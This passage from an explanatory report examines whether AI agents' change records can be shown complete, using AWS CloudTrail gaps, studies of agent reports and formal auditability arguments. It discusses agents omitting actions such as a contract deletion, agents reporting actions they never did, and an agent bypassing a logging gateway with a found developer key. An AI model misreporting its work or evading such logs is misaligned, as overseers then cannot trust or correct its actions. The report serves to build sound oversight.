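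When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the success rate fell to between 21 and 24 percent. This result is hard to interpret because picking one of four to six agents at random would be right about 17 to 25 percent of the time. But the other methods they tried had success rates of only 0 to 4 percent.

This kind of recovery can help establish who wrote a misleading report, but it can't show which files the agent deleted. It also works only if the company set it up before the agent started. Nian and colleagues add that signing a log afterwards can't rule out earlier changes to it.

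### The known-action test

A known-action test provides the list of actions needed to calculate the coverage rate. The tester performs a set of actions, keeps a list of them and looks for each one in the log. Datadog used this approach to find the missing Copilot Studio entries in 2025.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, did something similar on AWS. They had built a decoy S3 bucket that no legitimate user had reason to open, along with an AI agent that investigates anyone who does. To test the investigator, they ran ten scripted break-ins with data events switched on. They took the script's list of actions as the truth instead of CloudTrail, so that they would notice if an action produced no entry. The scripts included these actions:

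| What the script did | What CloudTrail should contain |
|---|---|
| Listed the bucket, then read one file | A list event, then a read event with the number of bytes sent |
| Read several files | One read event for each file |
| Tried to read a file without permission | An event with an AccessDenied error |
| Read a file, then deleted it | A read event, then a delete event |

In nine of the ten cases, the investigator's report included every call the script had made. In the tenth, the script listed the bucket, waited 20 minutes and then read a file. CloudTrail recorded both steps, but the investigating system closes a session after 15 minutes without activity, so it treated them as separate incidents. CloudTrail entries took about 25 seconds to arrive, much less than the five-minute average AWS quotes.

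The result is encouraging for CloudTrail, but the test was small. If the scripts made 50 calls in total, a log that randomly lost 1 percent of entries would still have had about a 60 percent chance of recording them all. Manivannan and Alharthi scored the reports themselves and tested only one service on one provider. They didn't test the S3 actions most likely to go unrecorded, such as deletions by a lifecycle rule.

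Before giving an agent access to its storage, a company could use the agent's account to run a script that makes every kind of change the agent will be able to make. The company could also tell the agent to make a fixed list of changes and see which ones its report mentions. The company would need to check the files too, because the agent might report a change it didn't make.

### What each study treats as the truth

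| Study | Record it tested | What it compared the record with | Could it find an action missing from the harness's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Final report | Harness's log of tool calls | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Final report | Conversation and tool records | No |
| Kaya and colleagues | Final report | Database before and after | Yes, if it left a lasting change in the database |
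| Dai and colleagues | Harness's record | Outside log of messages, programs and files | Yes, though the automatic check for omissions covers only messages |
| Manivannan and Alharthi | Investigator's report based on CloudTrail | Script's list of actions | Yes, if the action was on the list |

The two SWE-chat studies treat the session log as the truth, so they can't detect actions missing from it. If a harness failed to log a deletion, an agent's failure to mention it would not count as an omission, and an accurate mention of it could look false. The SWE-agent fault shows that harness logs can have gaps, but most SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, and neither study measured how complete Claude Code's logs were.

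None of the five studies uses a cloud log as ground truth. A company that checked its agents' reports only against CloudTrail would be doing so, and would miss any action absent from both the reports and the log. Similarly, the coverage rate would always be 100 percent if the list of relevant actions came from the log being tested.

Together, the studies give good reason not to accept an agent's report, or a sealed log from its harness, as a complete list of changes. They don't show how often capable agents leave changes to a company's cloud systems out of their reports. Researchers could measure this by giving such agents ordinary cloud work and comparing their reports with both the provider's log and the state of the systems before and after the work.

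A company can do a simple version of this for S3 by saving a list of every file in the buckets an agent can reach, before and after the task. Comparing the two lists would reveal the storage agent's 460 deletions even with data events off. The lists wouldn't show who deleted the files, and they would miss any file that the agent created and deleted in between.

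## 2026: when a claim that an agent's change record is complete can be supported

To support a claim that an agent's change record is complete, a company needs a second record that the agent and its operators don't control and that would have shown any change the agent left out. Zhao proves this under stated assumptions. AWS's default logs meet this requirement for changes to buckets but not for changes to the files inside them. The EU's new logging duties, which now start in December 2027, do not close this gap because they do not require an independent record.

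### What the claim has to specify

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy that the actions must meet, and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to check it, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. "Our agent's change record is complete" implies only one of them, the policy that every change the agent makes has a line in the record.

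The approach comes from professional auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than financial accounts, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Settling these points early also prevents a company from narrowing its claim after the claim fails. For example, if a reviewer finds an unreported file deletion, the company can't reply that it only meant to cover storage buckets.

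A claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if every covered action met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant, a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. A separate server issues and logs the grants. For one email in March, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no matching grant. That email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

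Another email has no grant on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Somebody may have approved a grant whose entry was lost with that log, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.

### Why the agent's own entries are not enough

Zhao's proofs treat the agent and the team that runs it as one party, which writes its own records and may sign them. They assume that this party may leave out an action but never invents one. They also assume that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the agent and its team cannot alter those records.

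A "world" in the proofs is a possible history of the period's actions and records that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

The central lemma concerns two worlds in which the reviewer would read identical records, but the claim is true in only one of them. Because the rule's verdict depends only on the records, it must be the same in both. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the worlds, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

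The result on coverage follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the reviewer reads only the agent's own entries, and the claim that they are complete is true.
2. Now imagine a world that is the same except that the agent also deleted one more file and left the deletion out.
3. The reviewer reads the same entries in both worlds, but the claim is false in the world with the extra deletion.
4. By the lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

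A sound rule that reads only the agent's entries can never return "supported" for a claim that the record is complete, however many entries there are. Even after a million accurate entries, the agent could have made one more change without recording it, and "supported" would then be wrong.

The proof also applies to a reviewer who has an independent record, if that record could not have included the extra action. For example, CloudTrail without data events does not log file deletions.

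Signatures and hash chains don't help for the same reason. In Dai and colleagues' tests, they verified even though replies were missing. The extra deletion changes none of the entries they protect, so even if an outsider kept a fingerprint of the log, it would be the same with or without the deletion.

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of an agent-logging tool called Vaara, proposes signed receipts with sequence numbers. If the agent acted three times and the log has receipts 0 and 2, the checker reports that receipt 1 is missing. An end marker lets it detect receipts removed from the end. This improves on signatures alone, which don't reveal that a receipt was removed. But an action that never produced a receipt was never given a number, so it leaves no gap. If the agent deleted a file through a script, for example, the deletion could easily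 go unnoticed.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines two other protections. Attestation helps establish that a record is authentic, and a transparency log shows that the record existed when someone registered it. Neither can show that the agent took no unrecorded actions. The paper also proposes that each service record the requests it receives, "not as reported by the Agent", which is more useful for establishing completeness. Kuehlewind and Birkholz submitted the design as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and the draft was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

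Refuting a claim that a record includes every action takes much less evidence than supporting it, because one missing action makes the claim false. To show that an action is missing, the reviewer needs good evidence that it happened and a complete copy of the record. For a change record, the copy is easy to get because it is the document the reviewer is checking.

Real agents and logs do not fully fit Zhao's assumptions. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes report things they never did. Such invented entries don't weaken the result on coverage, because they only add possibilities that the reviewer can't rule out. But a refutation should rely on the independent record rather than the agent's report.

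The assumption about independent writers matters more, since Microsoft lost some customers' logs in 2024 without any interference from those customers. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient to support a claim that a record is complete, and a reviewer still has to judge whether the independent log is reliable. Zhao has not tested the method on real records or measured how long a check takes.

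Zhao also leaves out materiality, the auditors' practice of disregarding errors too small to matter, so an unreported deletion of a temporary file contradicts the claim as much as an unreported deletion of a contract. A company that finds this too strict can exclude temporary files if it does so before the check.

### Twelve actions on AWS

Suppose an agent works in a company's AWS account on 2 November 2026 and takes 12 actions:

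- It creates an archive bucket and changes the access policy on an existing reports bucket.
- It writes six files. Four reports and a temporary worklist go into the archive, and a new price list replaces the old one in the reports bucket.
- It deletes three files: the worklist, a duplicate report and a signed contract. The report and the contract were in the reports bucket.
- It updates one supplier's row in a DynamoDB database table.

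The agent's change record lists 11 of these actions and omits the contract's deletion. A reviewer's findings depend on which logging the company switched on before the task. The trails in this table collect management events and the data events named.

| Logging | Actions in the log during the first 90 days | Actions in the log after Event history expires | Is the omission visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
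| Defaults only | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | No |
| Trail with S3 write events | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | Yes |
| Trail with S3 and DynamoDB write events | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Yes |

With the defaults, the log contains only the creation of the new bucket and the policy change, and both match lines in the agent's record. The other nine lines have no log entry because CloudTrail was not recording those kinds of action, so the missing entries are no reason for suspicion. Reconciliation finds nothing missing from the agent's record, but the reviewer would have read the same records if the contract were still in its bucket, so the correct verdict is "undecidable". The company could still truthfully announce that every CloudTrail entry matched, and a customer might well mistake this for proof that the record was complete.

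Once S3 write events are on, the log and the agent's record both contain 11 actions, but matching them entry by entry shows differences that comparing the totals would miss. The logging settings explain why the log lacks the database update, but the agent's record also lacks the contract change, which contradicts the claim that the record is complete.

If the agent had listed the contract, this log would match 11 of the 12 lines and contradict none, but the reviewer still couldn't tell whether the agent's record was complete. The agent could have changed another row in the database, and neither record would show it. This log is therefore enough to refute the claim that the record is complete, but the reviewer could support that claim only if DynamoDB write events were also logged.

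CloudTrail can record the row update because programs change DynamoDB tables through AWS's API. With a conventional SQL database, the agent would usually send its commands directly to the database, so the company would need that database's own audit log.

The contradiction is clear only if this agent alone uses the role in the CloudTrail entry. If the agent used an employee's credentials, the claim stays undecidable until another record shows whether the agent or the employee deleted the contract, as with the fourth email in Zhao's example.

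On 31 January 2027, 90 days after the task, the entries for the new bucket and the policy change expire from Event history. A company that relied on the defaults then has no CloudTrail entry for any of the 12 actions. A trail avoids this for as long as the company keeps the trail's log files. But a company that configured its trail to collect only data events, because Event history already contained the management events, would have entries for only 10 actions. It would have lost the entry for the policy change, which could be the most important of the 12.

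### Comparing the files before and after

A reviewer could also compare the account before and after the task, as Kaya and colleagues did with their databases. The company would save a list of its files with their sizes and hashes, the bucket settings and the table's contents. The differences would be one new bucket, one changed policy, four new reports, a changed price list, two missing files and a changed row. These are traces of 10 of the 12 actions.

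The contract is among them, so this method finds the omission even with data events off. It misses the worklist, which was created after the first list and deleted before the second. A list of file names alone would also miss the new price list, which has the same name as the old one.

A change that somebody later undoes can be more serious than a temporary file. If the agent opened the reports bucket to the public for ten minutes and then restored the old policy, the settings before and after would be identical, but a stranger could have downloaded every report. CloudTrail's free log records both policy changes by default. It therefore includes some changes that a comparison of settings would miss, which is a good reason to use both.

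In a live account, unlike in Kaya and colleagues' test databases, other people and programs may make changes during the same hour, and the comparison can't show who made them. The company could stop other accounts from writing to the buckets while the agent works, but probably not on a busy system.

S3 can also keep earlier versions of files. If the bucket has versioning on, the old price list survives when the agent replaces it. An ordinary deletion hides the contract behind a "delete marker" without destroying it. The reviewer can see that somebody deleted the contract and can restore it, which isn't possible from an audit log alone.

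Versioning has its own gaps. It is off by default in new buckets, so deleting the worklist in the archive would leave no trace there unless somebody had turned versioning on first. An agent with permission to delete particular versions can remove a file permanently, and a lifecycle rule can delete old versions. Versions don't identify the role that made each change, and they don't cover bucket policies or database rows.

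### Sending every action through a gateway

A gateway is a program that receives the agent's requests, records them and passes them on. Zhao's firm has a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. On AWS, a company could give the gateway the only credentials that can change the buckets and the table. The gateway would then record all 12 actions, including the worklist, and identify the agent behind each one. It could also block the deletion of the contract.

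The gateway's log is good evidence only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. If the agent finds a developer's access key on the same computer, it can call S3 directly, and the gateway's log will show no sign of it. The company can look for such calls by searching CloudTrail for changes to the buckets under any identity except the gateway's. Changes to files appear in CloudTrail only if data events are logged, so the company needs data events even with a gateway.

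A gateway also records requests but not all of their effects. If the agent sets a lifecycle rule, the gateway records the rule but not the deletions S3 later makes under it. If the agent uploads a file that triggers another program, the gateway does not record that program's changes. The gateway should save S3's reply to each request, because a request to delete a file doesn't prove that the file was deleted.

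The gateway's log is an independent record only if the team that operates the agent can't edit it. Most companies would probably do better to turn on write events in CloudTrail and compare the files before and after the agent runs. AWS writes the log entries, and the comparison can catch a lasting change that AWS failed to log. A gateway is worth the extra work when the company also wants to block some actions.

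### A statement the company could support

After the review, the company adds the contract to the change record and issues it as version 2. If it had both S3 and DynamoDB write events on, it could publish a statement like this:

> Between 09:00 and 11:00 UTC on 2 November 2026, the role archive-agent made 12 changes to S3 and DynamoDB in our main AWS account. Version 2 of its change record lists all of them. On 3 November we matched the record, in both directions, with CloudTrail's management events and its write data events for all S3 buckets and DynamoDB tables, in every region the role could use. AWS writes these entries, and the role had no permission to change the trail or its stored files. Logging was on from 1 November, and our test changes appeared in the log before the task began. We will keep the matched log entries until 3 November 2027. This statement does not cover reads, changes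 under any other role, deletions by lifecycle rules, or changes that other programs made in response to the agent's. We assume that CloudTrail delivered an entry for every covered change.

The company could shorten this claim for a sales page, but it should keep the full version where customers can read it, because leaving out any detail could make the claim misleading. For example, "all S3 buckets" has to include directory buckets, which a trail with only a basic selector leaves out.

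The role's permissions largely determine which data events the company needs to check what the role did. If the role can change only S3 and DynamoDB, and can't switch to another role, the company doesn't need data events from other services. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need is an inexpensive way to make a complete record possible. The company should save a copy of the permissions as they stood on the day of the changes, since a reviewer will otherwise have only the current ones.

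The final assumption, that CloudTrail lost nothing during the task, is the hardest to check. Test changes make it more believable but can't prove it. It would be more honest to keep the sentence that states this assumption, since every provider's log depends on the same one, though some companies will be tempted to drop it because it sounds like a weakness.

A company with only the default logs can still make a useful statement, as long as it does so within 90 days or has kept copies of the entries:

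> CloudTrail confirms that the agent created one bucket and changed one access policy. We have no independent record of its changes to files or database rows.

Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors which party writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. These questions matter especially when a vendor's agent works in the vendor's own AWS account, because the buyer may have no access to that account's logs. Without that access, the buyer can't check the vendor's claim that the record is complete, even if the claim is true.

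Neither statement establishes that a person approved the changes. Zhao proves separately that if only the agent's side records the approvals, no sound rule can support a claim that a person approved every action. CloudTrail would show that the role deleted the contract, but not that anybody had agreed to it. To claim that somebody had, a company needs an approval record that names the file and comes from another system. Even that wouldn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

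### Cost and privacy

Logging the ten data events in this example would cost about a thousandth of a cent at AWS's price. The larger costs are logging other people's changes in the same buckets and paying someone to match the records. Matching 12 lines takes a few minutes by hand, but a long task needs a script and an agent that saves its request identifiers. Some companies will object that full logging costs too much, and the European Committee for Standardization's draft of the international standard for AI logging, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), acknowledges that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down.

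Cost is a stronger objection to logging everything than to logging what the claim requires, which is only write events for the buckets and tables the agent can reach. If logging those events is still too expensive, the company can use the agent anyway and make a narrower claim, but it can't reasonably advertise a complete record.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a file's name may include a patient's or customer's name, and a log of everything done with an employee's credentials also records that employee's working day. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, note Google's warning that logs can become targets because they may contain sensitive inputs. A company that adds an independent record has another copy of this information to protect.

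Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a company collects, keeps and redacts evidence. Zhao likewise recommends that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs. To check this change record, the reviewer needs the role, time, action, target and result, but not file contents. The reviewer also doesn't need a log of reads, which in many workplaces would be the most intrusive part.

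The company could go further by replacing file names with hashes made using a secret key before giving the records to an outside reviewer. The same name always produces the same hash, so the reviewer could still find a deletion that the agent omitted. They could not tell that the file was a contract, so someone inside the company would have to look it up. This seems a good compromise for routine checks but a poor one for investigating a serious incident.

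### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Another objection is that the law will soon require these logs anyway. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation.

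Article 19 covers the provider, the organization that develops the system or puts its name on it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system, according to *record keeping*, a guide to the Act.

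These duties have not started yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
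| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that tidies a company's storage will probably not be high-risk, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not apply to it. An agent that ranks job applicants probably would be high-risk. The duties are valuable for such a system because they require automatic logs, which are better than an account the agent writes from memory, and require them to be kept for at least six months, about twice as long as AWS's Event history.

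But Article 12 covers the AI system's own log, and does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. By Zhao's argument, a log written only by the agent's side can't support a claim that nothing is missing, even if the company keeps it for ten years. The provider could therefore follow the Act and still be unable to show that its agent deleted only two files.

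The detailed requirements will come from standards. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the duties were postponed. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

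In May 2026, CEN sent out for comment *prEN 18229-1*, the draft most closely tied to Article 12. It leaves the provider to decide how much traceability a system needs for its intended purpose, and requires logs of events that meet criteria set in advance. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and its cause, which could take much longer than six months. The draft counts property damage as harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights, so losing a business contract would not usually qualify.

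The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Software vendors often use the word more narrowly when they describe hash chains, so a buyer who sees it in a vendor's documents should ask whether the vendor tested for missing entries or only altered ones.

*prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives more technical detail, and the European draft refers to it. It sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It also warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is reasonable, but it means anyone checking an agent may find no entry for an event that seemed unimportant beforehand. According to Zhao, the international standard had reached its final draft by late August 2026, and the European one was awaiting approval in September.

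Compliance checks will have similar limits if they rely on what companies say about their logs. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in companies' answers to questionnaires about the Act. It can flag missing event types, missing fields, retention under six months, logs kept by hand, and logs that don't identify the system's version. In a test on 41 answers about nine AI systems, it caught every case of short retention without a false alarm, though this check only requires comparing numbers. A questionnaire describes how a company set up its logging, so it can't show whether an agent left a particular deletion out of its record.

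Zhao suggests that standards call for each company to name a log writer independent of the agent for every kind of consequential action, and to routinely reconcile that writer's record with the agent's. For the agent on AWS, this would mean naming CloudTrail, turning on write events for S3 and DynamoDB, and matching CloudTrail's entries with the agent's after each task.
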